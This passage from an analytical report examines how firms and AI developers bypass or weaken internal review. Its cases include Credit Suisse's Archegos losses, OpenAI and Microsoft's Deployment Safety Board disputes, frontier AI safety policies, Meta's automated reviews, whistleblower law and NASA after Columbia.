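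There was also some evidence that trades bypassed the required review. A 2018 guideline required a committee of business heads and the head of the business's risk unit to approve any single swap trade above $250 million. The committee appears to have stopped meeting in 2020, and its members approved trades by email. When the credit risk analyst asked about some large positions, the head of the risk unit investigated and concluded that traders had sought approval for only some of the large trades. It is unclear whether the guideline applied to a series of smaller trades that added up to more than $250 million.

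After losing $214 million on another fund in 2020, Credit Suisse created a senior committee for risky clients, but one member said it had no "teeth". The committee discussed Archegos that September and decided to revisit it at a future meeting, without setting a date. It next discussed Archegos in March 2021, when it decided to ask for $250 million in margin if the client didn't agree to new terms within about a week. The terms the bank had already proposed would have required about $1.3 billion.

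Under the committee's rules, a case went to the investment bank's chief executive only if the members disagreed. They rarely challenged one another, so the problem went no higher. The chief executive and the group's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing about Archegos on 24 March, when it told the bank it couldn't meet its next margin call.

The directors and their lawyers found no fraud, illegal conduct or ill intent. The bank's systems identified the risk, but its staff failed to act on it. That explanation fits the evidence better than deliberate evasion does, because staff discussed the breach every week with the department that set the limit, which people trying to hide a breach don't usually do. Like Lehman Brothers, the bank raised limits it had already exceeded, but here the reviewers helped raise them.

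*Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, a commentary in *Risk.net*, objected that the investigation's findings left out a US rule requiring a dealer's board or chief executive to review quarterly reports on its risk exposures. Those reports could have brought Archegos to the attention of senior people much earlier, and it isn't known who at Credit Suisse was responsible for them.

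Credit Suisse removed nine executives, punished 23 people in all and recovered about $70 million in pay, according to BloombergQuint's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos*. It also set strict time limits for dealing with breaches. This addresses the main weakness, which was that earlier approvals gave Archegos no firm deadline to get back under its limits.

### The Deployment Safety Board

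OpenAI and Microsoft created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review AI models before release. The best-known dispute about the board concerns a 2022 test in India. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users there. Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance, and reportedly against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

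Microsoft changed its account of the tests. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, raised the matter in The New York Times in June 2024, a Microsoft spokesman first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. He later acknowledged that Bing had run small tests with an early version of what became GPT-4, and said the joint board had not reviewed them beforehand but had approved them afterwards. If so, Microsoft bypassed the review, regardless of how risky the tests were. The board could still have stopped later tests, but it could not protect people who had already used the model.

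According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, Sam Altman did not mention the test to OpenAI's directors at a meeting he attended. The article added that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that the test was one of the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman in 2023.

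The other dispute is over whether one model needed the joint board's approval. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in Musk's lawsuit that Altman had told her the legal team had decided a new model could skip the review. She said this was false, according to AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*. Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo and reported that OpenAI's top lawyer did not confirm Altman's account when Murati asked him.

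Murati's testimony carries weight because she gave it under oath and had worked directly with Altman on releases, but it doesn't establish that he meant to deceive her. GPT-4 Turbo was a newer version of a model already on the market, so people could reasonably have disagreed about whether it needed a separate review. Altman may also have misunderstood the lawyers. A rule that only a named lawyer could exempt a model, in writing, would have settled the question quickly. Without one, Murati's best option was to ask the lawyer herself, which she did.

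### Who advises and who decides at AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish rules on who may approve a model that could cause severe harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks in May, but said in August that it was rewriting the rules. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The table uses the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

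| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Part played by the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders | OpenAI's leadership | A board committee oversees the decisions. |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, with comments from other staff and usually from outsiders | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together | The directors and a separate trust hear about the decision afterwards. In one situation both must approve. |
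| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare a safety case | An internal governance body | None specified |

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company's advisory group can recommend approval, more testing or stronger safeguards. The company's leaders may reject that advice, which would be an override. If they decide without asking the group, they are still within the rules, but there is no advice to record.

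OpenAI can also change its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Outsiders can object to an announced change, which they could not do when Credit Suisse changed Archegos's limits. But the same executives who want to release a model can decide that the conditions are met.

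Anthropic gives its designated reviewer more formal authority. The duties of the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, include approving relevant decisions on developing and releasing models. The officer also shares the final decision on each risk report with the chief executive. On a plain reading, either can block approval. The policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree.

The exception in the table concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its models add relatively little danger because other companies' models pose similar risks. If this argument plays a "major role" in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must approve the risk report. That is a strong safeguard, but the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the role was major. If the chief executive and the officer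 make that judgment, they also control whether the board and the Trust have to approve the report.

Anthropic handles a similar question about redactions better. The company must get an outside review of a risk report that covers models above a certain level of capability if the public version leaves out too much. Any one of the chief executive, the officer, the board or the trust can decide that it does, so no executive can block the review by calling the redactions minor. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review at any time, and the choice of reviewer has required its approval, according to Anthropic's (2026) list of changes.

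These rules have changed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The 2026 policy makes a commitment to delay depend partly on what competitors do. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy in consultation with the trust, and the company publishes them, so critics who think the new limit is weaker can see what changed and object. At Credit Suisse, by contrast, even the heads of the business that served Archegos said they knew little about the client's breaches.

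Google DeepMind's framework is the hardest to assess. It requires an appropriate governance body to find the safety case adequate before a model with certain dangerous capabilities goes on general release. An earlier version named several internal councils as examples. Outsiders can't tell from these descriptions who has the final say, or what happens when the people who tested a model disagree with the body that clears it.

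### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta's plan to automate most of its risk reviews makes human review the exception. Until 2025, according to NPR, a product team generally needed approval from human reviewers to launch an update. Under the new system, the team usually fills in a questionnaire about its project and immediately receives a decision listing the risks and requirements. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements.

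People still review some projects, but no longer by default, so a lot depends on how teams answer the questionnaire. Teams may not mention risks they don't recognize, and a team in a hurry has a reason to describe its project as routine. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, but internal documents seen by NPR showed it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

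In October 2025 Meta cut staff in its risk organization. Business Insider reported that Michel Protti, the chief compliance and privacy officer, attributed the cuts to the move from manual to more automated reviews. Meta said it was restructuring to reflect a more mature program and to innovate faster while keeping high compliance standards.

Automation may well improve the review of routine changes. Software applies the same rule every time, and people who no longer check trivial updates have more time for difficult ones. But they gain less time if the company then lets some of them go. Meta could measure the effect by having human reviewers recheck a random sample of automated approvals without seeing the software's answer. If a product group makes 1,000 launches a year and the software clears 900, then even if only 2% of those approvals were serious mistakes, there would be 18 harmful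 launches that no reviewer had seen.

### Should executives be able to overrule reviewers?

Executives have a good argument for keeping the power to override reviewers. A reviewer may be blamed for a loan that fails but seldom for refusing a good one. Suppose a loan has a 90% chance of earning €2 million and a 10% chance of losing €10 million. On average it earns €0.8 million, so a bank that can absorb the loss should usually make it. A reviewer who worries only about being blamed for the loss would refuse. Reviewers may also take too long, because it is the bank that loses the customer who goes elsewhere.

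But an executive whose bonus depends on growth has the opposite bias. If the chance of a loss rises to 20%, the same loan loses €0.4 million on average, and the executive may still want it. Credit Suisse received about $16 million in revenue from Archegos in 2020 and lost more than 340 times that amount in the default. The people who had been afraid of upsetting the client did not pay for most of that loss. The power to override should therefore belong to someone who is accountable for both missed business and losses, usually someone senior to the head of the business that wants the deal.

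Urgency is a weaker argument for avoiding review altogether. The Credit Suisse executives who approved big trades by email had a fair point, since a trader can't wait three months for the next committee meeting. But an email takes minutes and leaves a record, so the need for speed doesn't explain why nobody sought approval for some trades. OpenAI said its 2023 rules gave the advisory group a fast-track process for emergencies. A company can also let an executive act first in a real emergency, if it tells the reviewer the same day and the permission expires within, say, a week unless someone more senior renews it.

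AI companies face a harder version of the problem, because delay may harm people outside the company. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. This may be true, but every developer that considers itself careful can use the same argument against its own reviewers, and none can easily test it. That is a good reason to take the decision away from executives who would gain from the release, as Anthropic does by requiring approval from both its board and its trust.

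## When a reorganization counts as a removal

If Elena sued her bank over the chief executive's six changes, she could make two claims. The first is that the bank had in effect removed her without the board approval that EU law requires. To decide that claim, a court would look at what happened to her post. The second is that the bank retaliated, meaning it treated her badly because she had raised a concern the law protects. For that claim, a court would also have to decide why the bank acted, and the bank would answer that it was only reorganizing.

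### How much harm a transfer must do

The leading US test for retaliation comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006). Sheila White drove a forklift in a railway yard. After she complained of sexual harassment, the railway moved her to ordinary track work. It later suspended her without pay for 37 days, then reinstated her with back pay. She sued under Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work.

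The Court held that an employer's act is serious enough if it is "materially adverse", meaning it might well dissuade a reasonable worker from complaining about discrimination. The act doesn't have to affect pay or other formal terms of the job. Both kinds of work fell within White's job description, but track work was dirtier, harder and less prestigious, so the jury could reasonably find that the move met the test. The suspension met it too, because many people would find a month without pay a serious hardship even if the money came later.

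The test depends on context. The Court said it is normally trivial for a supervisor not to invite an employee to lunch, but leaving her out of a weekly training lunch that helps her career might well deter a complaint. A reviewer whom executives no longer invite to risk meetings could make a similar argument.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024) set a lower threshold for challenging a transfer as discrimination. Jatonya Muldrow was a police sergeant who had spent nine years in plain clothes in the department's Intelligence Division. A new commander asked to replace her with a man, and the department moved her to a uniformed job supervising neighborhood patrols. She kept her rank and pay but lost her work with senior officials, her unmarked car and her regular hours. The lower courts rejected her sex discrimination claim because they thought the harm was too small.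 The Supreme Court held that she needed to show only "some harm", not significant harm, to an identifiable term or condition of her job. It sent the case back without deciding whether the department had moved her because she was a woman.

Muldrow's losses resemble those of a sidelined reviewer, but the ruling is about discrimination, and the Court kept the stricter *White* test for retaliation. It reasoned that minor acts don't deter people from complaining, so a ban meant to protect complaints need not cover them. Under Title VII, if a bank transfers a risk officer because she is a woman, she has to show some harm. If it transfers her because she complained of sex discrimination, she has to show significant harm. If it transfers her because she objected to a loan, Title VII gives her no claim.

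### Reorganization as a defense

Trevor Murray sued the Swiss bank UBS, which blamed a reorganization for the loss of his job. Murray wrote research on mortgage securities for the bank's customers, and securities rules required him to certify that his work was independent. In December 2011 and January 2012 he told his supervisor, Michael Schumacher, that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant his reports. He later said that he was being left out of meetings. Schumacher told him to write what the business wanted and then recommended that UBS cut his post.

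Schumacher also suggested moving Murray to a trading desk job without certification duties. If the traders had agreed to take him, UBS would have lost an independent researcher without dismissing anyone. They declined, and UBS fired him in February 2012. The bank has said it fired him as part of a cost-cutting campaign that eliminated thousands of jobs (Carrier Management, 2024). At the trial, it cited difficult markets and a $2 billion loss on a trading desk in London.

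Murray sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron fraud. The act protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud or a breach of securities law. A warning that a bank is taking too much risk doesn't qualify unless the employee reasonably believes the risk also involves fraud or such a breach.

Under the Act, the employee has to show that the report was probably a "contributing factor" in what the employer did. The employer then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the employee doesn't also have to prove "retaliatory intent", which it understood as something like hostility. An employer therefore can't defend itself just by showing that it meant well. According to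 Employment Law Worldview's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds SOX Whistleblowers Not Required to Show Retaliatory Intent*, it would not have helped UBS to believe that Murray would be happier in a job without certification duties.

Reorganization is a weaker defense than it may seem, because the employer has to explain why it chose a particular person as well as why it needed cuts. Suppose a bank closes 20 of a department's 100 posts after a bad year. The bad year explains why 20 people had to go, but not why the reviewer was one of them. The bank has to show that it would have chosen her even if she had never complained. A list of posts to close, drawn up before her complaint, would be good evidence. So would a rule that the bank applied to everyone, such as closing the newest posts first.

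The defense still protects employers who would have made the same cut anyway. UBS and business groups argued that without an intent requirement, innocent companies would be liable for ordinary personnel decisions. The Court answered that the defense exists to prevent this, though it accepted that Congress had chosen a standard that protects employers less than it could have.

#### The later history of Murray's case

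Murray won $903,300 from UBS after a jury trial in 2017. After the Supreme Court sent the case back, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighboring states, threw out the verdict again in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025). The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. Two of the three appeals judges thought this was too broad, because the whistleblower's report must actually have helped cause the firing. They gave the example of a company that asks a lawyer about the risk of a lawsuit before it fires a whistleblower. The report affects how the firing happens, but it may play no part in the decision to fire.

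In his *Murray v UBS Securities Petition* (2025), Murray argued that eight other federal appeals courts used the definition that the Second Circuit had rejected. The Second Circuit had replied that none of the cases he cited was about jury instructions. On 24 November 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the dispute (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, 2025). A judge then ordered a full retrial, Jarvis reported in February 2026 (*UBS Whistleblower To Get Full Retrial On Long-Running Case*). The next month, UBS told the court that it had agreed in principle to settle, according to Bloomberg Law's *UBS Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to Be Whistleblower* (2026), which gave no terms.

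The Supreme Court's ruling on intent still applies nationwide. But in New York, where many large banks are based, employees who sue in federal court under the Act must now meet the Second Circuit's stricter definition of a contributing factor.

### Whistleblower rules in Europe and California

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, is more explicit about methods short of dismissal. Its Article 19, printed in *Chapter VI Protection Measures*, prohibits any form of retaliation and gives a list of examples. Several of them are ways to sideline someone:

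- demotion, or withholding a promotion
- a transfer of duties, a change of workplace or hours, or a pay cut
- withholding training
- a negative performance assessment
- coercion, intimidation, harassment or ostracism

Retaliation can also be an omission, as KG Legal's *Whistleblowers* explains, so a company can retaliate by not sending a reviewer the papers for a meeting. Under the Directive, once an employee shows that she made a protected report and suffered a detriment, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted on duly justified grounds.

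The Directive's main limit is that it protects only reports about breaches of certain EU laws, not warnings about bad business decisions. When Elena told the risk committee that the bank lent too much against offices, she was criticizing its judgment. She would come closer to making a protected report if she told the bank or its supervisor that the new committee for important clients kept her out of material risk decisions, because EU banking law requires her function to take part in them. But the Directive would then protect her only against retaliation for that report, and wouldn't undo the changes she reported.

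California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, has a similar limit. It protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the text on FindLaw, a developer may not retaliate against them for disclosing a violation of the law's transparency rules or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can make the disclosure to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or their own manager, so an internal objection can qualify.

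Under SB 53, a "catastrophic risk" has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that this threshold may discourage reports, because the potential harm from a new kind of risk is hard to estimate. Suppose a tester tells her manager that the company has cut a four-week safety test to one week. She may not be able to show that more than 50 people are in danger. But SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so if the company promised the longer test in its framework, she could report the violation instead.

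SB 53 divides the burden of proof much as Sarbanes-Oxley does. The employer has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it had "legitimate, independent reasons" for what it did. The whistleblower section doesn't list forms of retaliation, so courts may have to decide whether a new reporting line or a smaller compute budget counts as retaliation. The section also doesn't cover contractors or outside evaluators, although AI companies use both for safety tests.

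### A data protection officer and a judge

Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the EU come closer to Elena's first claim, that a reorganization can amount to removal.

The first case concerned a German company, Leistritz, that dismissed its data protection officer in July 2018, five months after the officer took the role. Leistritz said it was restructuring and would outsource the work. German law allows a company to dismiss such an officer only for "just cause", a reason serious enough to end an employment contract without notice. The GDPR only forbids dismissing or penalising officers for performing their tasks. A German court asked whether the national rule could be stricter.

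In *Leistritz* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU held that national law could require just cause for dismissing a data protection officer, as long as it didn't undermine the aims of the GDPR. The law firm Wiggin notes that a national rule would undermine them if, for example, it forced a company to keep an officer who no longer had the necessary professional qualities. The court left it to the German courts to decide whether the company's restructuring was genuine and whether it was just cause. An officer's protection against dismissal in a genuine restructuring therefore depends on the country.

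The judges also read the GDPR's ban as covering any decision that ends an officer's duties and either penalises the officer or puts them at a disadvantage. In a follow-up case against another German company, X-FAB, an employee lost the data protection post but kept the employment contract. SCL's *CJEU rules on dismissal of a data protection officer under the GDPR* reports that the Court again accepted Germany's just-cause rule. For these officers, at least, losing the post can count as dismissal even if the officer stays on the payroll.

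The second judgment is about Waldemar Żurek, a Polish judge who had criticized his government. In August 2018 his court transferred him from one division to another without his consent, and a single judge of Poland's Supreme Court dismissed his challenge. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Transfers without consent of a judge from one court to another* (2021) explains that such a transfer can undermine the principle of irremovability, which protects judges from losing their office over unwelcome rulings. The Court reasoned that a government could use transfers to control what judges decide, as The Irish Times reports in *EU court questions legality of Polish judicial reforms*. National law must therefore provide safeguards and a remedy.

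The Court held that the order dismissing Żurek's challenge was void if the single judge's appointment had clearly broken fundamental rules on setting up the court, and it left the Polish court to apply that test. It did not declare the transfer unlawful, although Baczynska and Wlodarczak-Semczuk (2021) reported that it had found Poland in breach for forcing the transfer.

A later case is even closer to that of a reviewer who keeps her title but gets no files. The governing body of a Polish court took away all of a judge's cases, without objective criteria or any duty to give reasons. In *D. K. (Withdrawal of cases from a judge)* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that EU law does not allow this and that national courts must disregard such a decision.

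Neither Polish case would bind a court deciding whether Elena's bank had "removed" her. Both rest on the right to an independent judge, and a risk officer isn't a judge. A bank also has better reasons to move its staff than a government has to move judges. But their reasoning could still apply, because the EU rule on risk officers is also meant to protect someone whose conclusions may be unwelcome. Her lawyers could argue that a rule against removal does little to protect her if the bank can move her away from the decisions it hired her to check.

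### What a court can restore

Winning a retaliation case can get an employee money or her job back, but it seldom restores the staff and authority her function had. Sarbanes-Oxley allows reinstatement, back pay and compensation. If Elena won reinstatement two years after a transfer, she might return to a function with 31 people instead of 40 and no say over loans below €50 million.

The table applies the rules to each of the six changes, assuming that Elena had already made a protected report and could show that each change was a response to it. The answers are interpretations of the rules, and a particular court might decide differently.

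| Change | Harm a court might recognize | What an employee might win | What would probably stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elena moves to the software project | A transfer of duties, which Article 19 names | Her old duties, or compensation | Powers the bank has since given to others |
| She reports to the chief financial officer | Uncertain, unless her pay or appraisal suffers | A corrected bonus or appraisal | The reporting line |
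| The property unit closes | A transfer of the six analysts' duties | Compensation, or possibly their old jobs | The unit's closure |
| A hiring freeze shrinks the function | Probably none, since nobody lost a job | Probably nothing | The nine empty posts |
| Loan files arrive late | Possibly exclusion, if it is serious enough | Compensation | The lending departments' control of the files |
| A new committee approves large loans | Probably none to any employee | Probably nothing | The committee's power to approve |

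The last three changes may do the most damage to the bank's decisions, but they are also the ones where harm to an individual is hardest to prove. Article 19 covers any form of retaliation, so Elena could argue that the hiring freeze was aimed at her. The bank would reply that nobody's terms of employment had changed. A bank supervisor could act on the bank's governance whether or not Elena had a claim, but most AI safety teams have no such supervisor.

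Speed also matters. Murray's dispute lasted 14 years, too long for a judgment to help anyone who relied on his research in 2012. SB 53 is better designed because it lets a covered employee ask a California court for a temporary order once there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. The court must consider whether refusing would discourage other employees, and the order stays in force if the company appeals. Such an order could stop a transfer before the employee's team breaks up. It is less clear whether a judge would also order a company to restore a safety team's computing power.

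Penalties probably won't change a large company's behavior either. LawAI notes that California's labor commissioner can fine an employer only up to $10,000 for a violation of the whistleblower protections, although SB 53's "large" developers have annual revenue above $500 million. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. A lawsuit could be much more expensive, since the company may have to pay damages and the employee's legal fees.

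Courts have good reason to be cautious here. A judge who ordered a bank to keep a 40-person risk team would be deciding how to run the bank, usually with less information than its directors have. A company also needs to be able to close a team that does poor work, even if someone on it has just reported a violation.

### Signs that a reorganization is more than that

Companies rarely record that they reorganized a team to silence it, so courts and boards have to rely on indirect evidence. In Murray's case, for example, the Second Circuit itself acknowledged in 2022 that UBS had fired him soon after he complained and that Schumacher had previously given him a good review. Four signs are worth checking, though each can have an innocent explanation.

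- **Timing.** Compare the date of the objection with the date when planning began, not when the company announced the change. If a draft chart with the same changes existed three months before the objection, the objection can't have caused them. A company can still speed up or alter an old plan because of an objection, so the board should compare the drafts too.
- **Stated reasons.** Check whether the company gives everyone the same reason and whether its later behavior fits. If a bank closes a €150,000 post to save money and fills a nearly identical one for €160,000 two months later, cost wasn't the reason. But managers also describe the same decision differently for harmless reasons, for instance to spare a colleague embarrassment.
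- **Decision rights.** Find out who has the reviewer's old powers now. If it is another independent reviewer, the company may have kept the check and changed only the person. If it is the executives under review, or nobody, the company has weakened the check whatever it intended.
- **Comparable teams.** Look at what happened to teams that hadn't objected. A bank that cuts risk, compliance and audit by 15% each can say that it treated them alike. If it cuts the other two by 5% and risk by 30%, it needs a reason specific to risk, such as the sale of a business that the risk staff used to monitor.

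A board can look at a reviewer's decision rights to tell whether the reviewer has been sidelined. The other signs mostly help it judge why. The board can repair the review without knowing the motive, but it needs to establish the motive to discipline an executive. A court needs at least to connect the change with a protected report.

### How far timing should change a board's mind

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a board thinks, before considering the timing, that there is a 20% chance that executives intended a reorganization to weaken a reviewer. Suppose also that 60% of reorganizations with that intent come soon after an objection, compared with 15% of other reorganizations. If this one came soon after an objection, the probability that executives intended it to weaken the reviewer would rise to 50%.

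Out of 100 reorganizations, 20 are then hostile, and 12 of those follow an objection. The other 80 are ordinary, and 12 of those follow one too. So among the 24 that come soon after an objection, half are hostile. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.15) = 0.12 / 0.24 = 50%

The timing raises the probability from 20% to 50%. That is enough for a board to ask for documents, but not to accuse anyone. It would also fall just short in an ordinary civil case, where a claimant has to show that the claim is more likely than not to be true. The comparison with a Sarbanes-Oxley case is rough, because the employee there has to prove only that the report contributed to the decision, not that there was hostile intent.

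The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If only 5% of reorganizations are hostile, the same timing raises the probability that this one was hostile to about 17%. Timing also matters less when the reviewer objects often. If 90% of hostile reorganizations and 80% of ordinary ones come soon after an objection, the probability rises only from 20% to 22%. Timing is more informative when the objection was unusual, such as the first one the reviewer had taken to the board.

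Suppose the board now puts the probability that the reorganization was hostile at 50%, and that executives under review take over the reviewer's decision rights in 50% of hostile cases and 10% of ordinary ones. If the board finds that this happened, the probability rises to 83%. If it finds that the reviewer kept those rights, the probability falls to about 36%. These calculations assume that this sign and the earlier one are independent once the motive is known. If they tend to occur together for some other reason, such as a merger that reorganizes every team, the board would be counting some of the same evidence twice.

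Nobody has measured these percentages for real companies, so the example can't show how common hostile reorganizations are. A board can still use the method by writing down its own estimates before it investigates, which makes it harder to adjust them afterwards to suit a favored executive.

### The companies nobody investigated

The published cases can't supply the missing percentages, because investigators didn't choose the cases at random. Lehman Brothers, MF Global, Washington Mutual and HBOS all failed or needed a rescue, which is why outsiders got to read internal emails and question executives. No bankruptcy examiner investigates why a bank moved its risk officer if the bank then does well for ten years.

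Suppose that 200 of 1,000 banks sideline their risk officer, and that 10% of banks later fail whether or not they did so. A researcher who studies only the 100 failures will find 20 banks that sidelined their risk officer and then collapsed, each of which will make a persuasive story, but will miss the 180 that did the same and survived. To find out whether sidelining matters, the researcher has to compare the share of banks that sidelined their risk officer among the failures with the share among the survivors. In this example both shares are 20%, because sidelining makes no difference.

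After a collapse, people also see an ignored warning as wise and the transfer of the person who gave it as suspicious. Risk officers who warned of losses that never came have less reason to tell their stories, and fewer people would listen.

The same selection that can exaggerate the effects of sidelining can also hide how often it happens. A company that weakens its reviewers and gets lucky doesn't appear in any report, so the practice may be more common than the known cases suggest. Settlements, such as Paul Moore's with HBOS, also remove cases from view. The AI examples have a different bias, toward companies that get press attention. None of those companies has collapsed, but reporters follow OpenAI closely enough to cover its reorganizations, while a smaller developer could close its safety team without anyone outside noticing.

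A fairer study would start from the reorganizations instead of the disasters. Bank supervisors could attempt one using the maps of reporting lines that EU banks now have to keep. They could list every change to a risk officer's post over several years, record who had objected to what before each change, and follow all the banks, including those where nothing went wrong.

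## Protecting the review function as well as the person

The consent rule in Article 76 protects only Elena's post, and her chief executive weakened her without removing her from it. To stop him, a rule would have had to protect the duties, staff, budget, information and role in decisions that she needs to do the job. Regulators and professional bodies have already written such rules, but each covers only some of the six moves.

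### Luxembourg counts a transfer as a departure

Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF, closes the simplest loophole by counting an internal transfer as a "departure". Its *Prudential Procedure for the Appointment of Members of the Management Body* (2022) treats the transfer of a key person at a bank the same way as resignation, dismissal or agreed termination. The definition covers the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit and, at significant banks, the chief financial officer.

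A bank must get a decision or written agreement from the supervisory side of its board before moving its head of risk to another job. It must immediately inform the supervisor, attach that agreement and justify the move in detail, including every argument that influenced the decision or that it gave the head of risk. The notice goes to the European Central Bank for banks it supervises directly and to the CSSF for the others. If the supervisor sees weaknesses in the bank's governance, it can order the bank to correct them promptly. When a head of risk resigns, the bank must pass on all the reasons the person gave, which makes a forced exit harder to disguise.

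A procedure like this might have shown why Lehman Brothers moved Madelyn Antoncic to a policy job in 2007. Lehman praised her when it announced the move, but under this procedure it would also have had to give its supervisor the reasons for the decision. It could still have made those reasons sound better than they were, but misleading a supervisor is riskier than flattering someone in a press release.

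The procedure defines an internal transfer as a change of function. If Elena keeps her title while spending two years on a software project, her bank can argue that her function hasn't changed. The bank also must notify the supervisor of a transfer but doesn't need its approval. The CSSF said in its *Publication of the Law of 5 May 2026 transposing Directive (EU) 2024/1619* (2026) that it would adapt the procedure after the EBA updated its guidelines on the suitability of directors and key staff.

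### Who decides the budget

The clearest EU rule on a reviewer's budget applied only to banks that used their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against operational risk. Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events such as fraud. Banks needed a supervisor's permission to use these models, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/959* (2018) set out what the supervisor had to check first.

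Its Article 8 required either the head of risk or a member of the board's supervisory side, "and not … a business unit or executive function", to allocate the operational risk function's budget. The rule had some force because a supervisor could refuse the permission. But it didn't protect the head of risk's own budget. If a chief executive cut that from €6 million to €4.5 million, the head of risk would still decide how much went to operational risk, but would have 25% less to divide.

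The EU has since replaced these models with a single standard formula, so banks no longer need the permission. In August 2026, the EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on operational risk management framework* (2026) proposed new rules for all banks. The draft keeps close versions of the old requirements on the function head's experience, independence and contact with the board, but drops the budget clause and requires only "adequate resources". The consultation is open until 31 December 2026 and includes a question about resources, so people who want the clause back can still ask for it.

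The same draft addresses dissolution well. If other departments oversee some kinds of operational risk, the central function would still have to keep an independent view across the whole institution and be able to prove it. At OpenAI, the reported division of preparedness work by subject raised doubts about who still had that view. The EBA would also require banks to track approved exceptions to limits and management overrides, where relevant.

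Internal auditors have broader formal protection. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the board approves the audit function's budget and resource plan and gives it unrestricted access to information, people and property (Wolters Kluwer, 2024). The board also authorizes the appointment and removal of the head of audit, but it only gives senior management input on that person's pay and appraisal. In its summary of the 2023 consultation draft, BDO's *Global Internal Audit Standards 2024* includes meetings between the board and the head of audit without senior management.

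A board can still approve a budget that is too small, because it may not know what the work costs. Suppose an auditor plans 30 audits at €100,000 each and the executives propose a budget of €2.4 million. The auditor can use the resource plan to show the directors which six audits the function would have to drop.

The Institute can't order a board to follow its standards. When auditors can't meet a requirement, the head of audit must document and report the reason, the effect and what the auditors did instead. This creates a useful record, but the person who has to report the problem may already be in trouble. An outside assessor also checks the audit function, normally every five years.

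### NASA after the Columbia accident

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts, because foam from the fuel tank had damaged the left wing at launch. During the flight, engineers wanted photographs of the wing, but managers didn't try to get them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organization as well as the foam. The shuttle program paid for much of its own safety work, and its managers were also responsible for cost and schedule.

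The investigators recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or program cost. Only this authority could waive technical standards. It would also independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch and decide which events counted as anomalies. This last power mattered because foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights, and managers had come to accept it.

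NASA adopted much of this in a weaker form. It opened an engineering and safety center in 2003, then made its chief engineer the independent technical authority, acting through senior engineers with written warrants. Under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, it soon replaced the warrants with a system that worked through the engineering departments of its field centers. NASA's rules still require that people who hold technical authority over a program be funded from outside it. But they don't form a separate organization, and the administrator settles disputes that aren't resolved at lower levels.

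In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety opposed launching the shuttle Discovery before engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, decided to launch. The two didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery landed safely in July. That doesn't prove Griffin was right, since even a flight with a 5% chance of disaster usually lands safely. But there was a record of who objected, why, and who accepted the risk, which a board needs to judge an override.

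The shuttle's later record is too short to show whether the reforms worked. NASA lost two crews in the first 113 flights and none in the remaining 22. At the earlier loss rate, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been about 68%. NASA also changed the tank and inspected the shuttles in orbit, so any improvement couldn't be attributed to the reorganization alone.

### Decisions that can't go ahead without a signature

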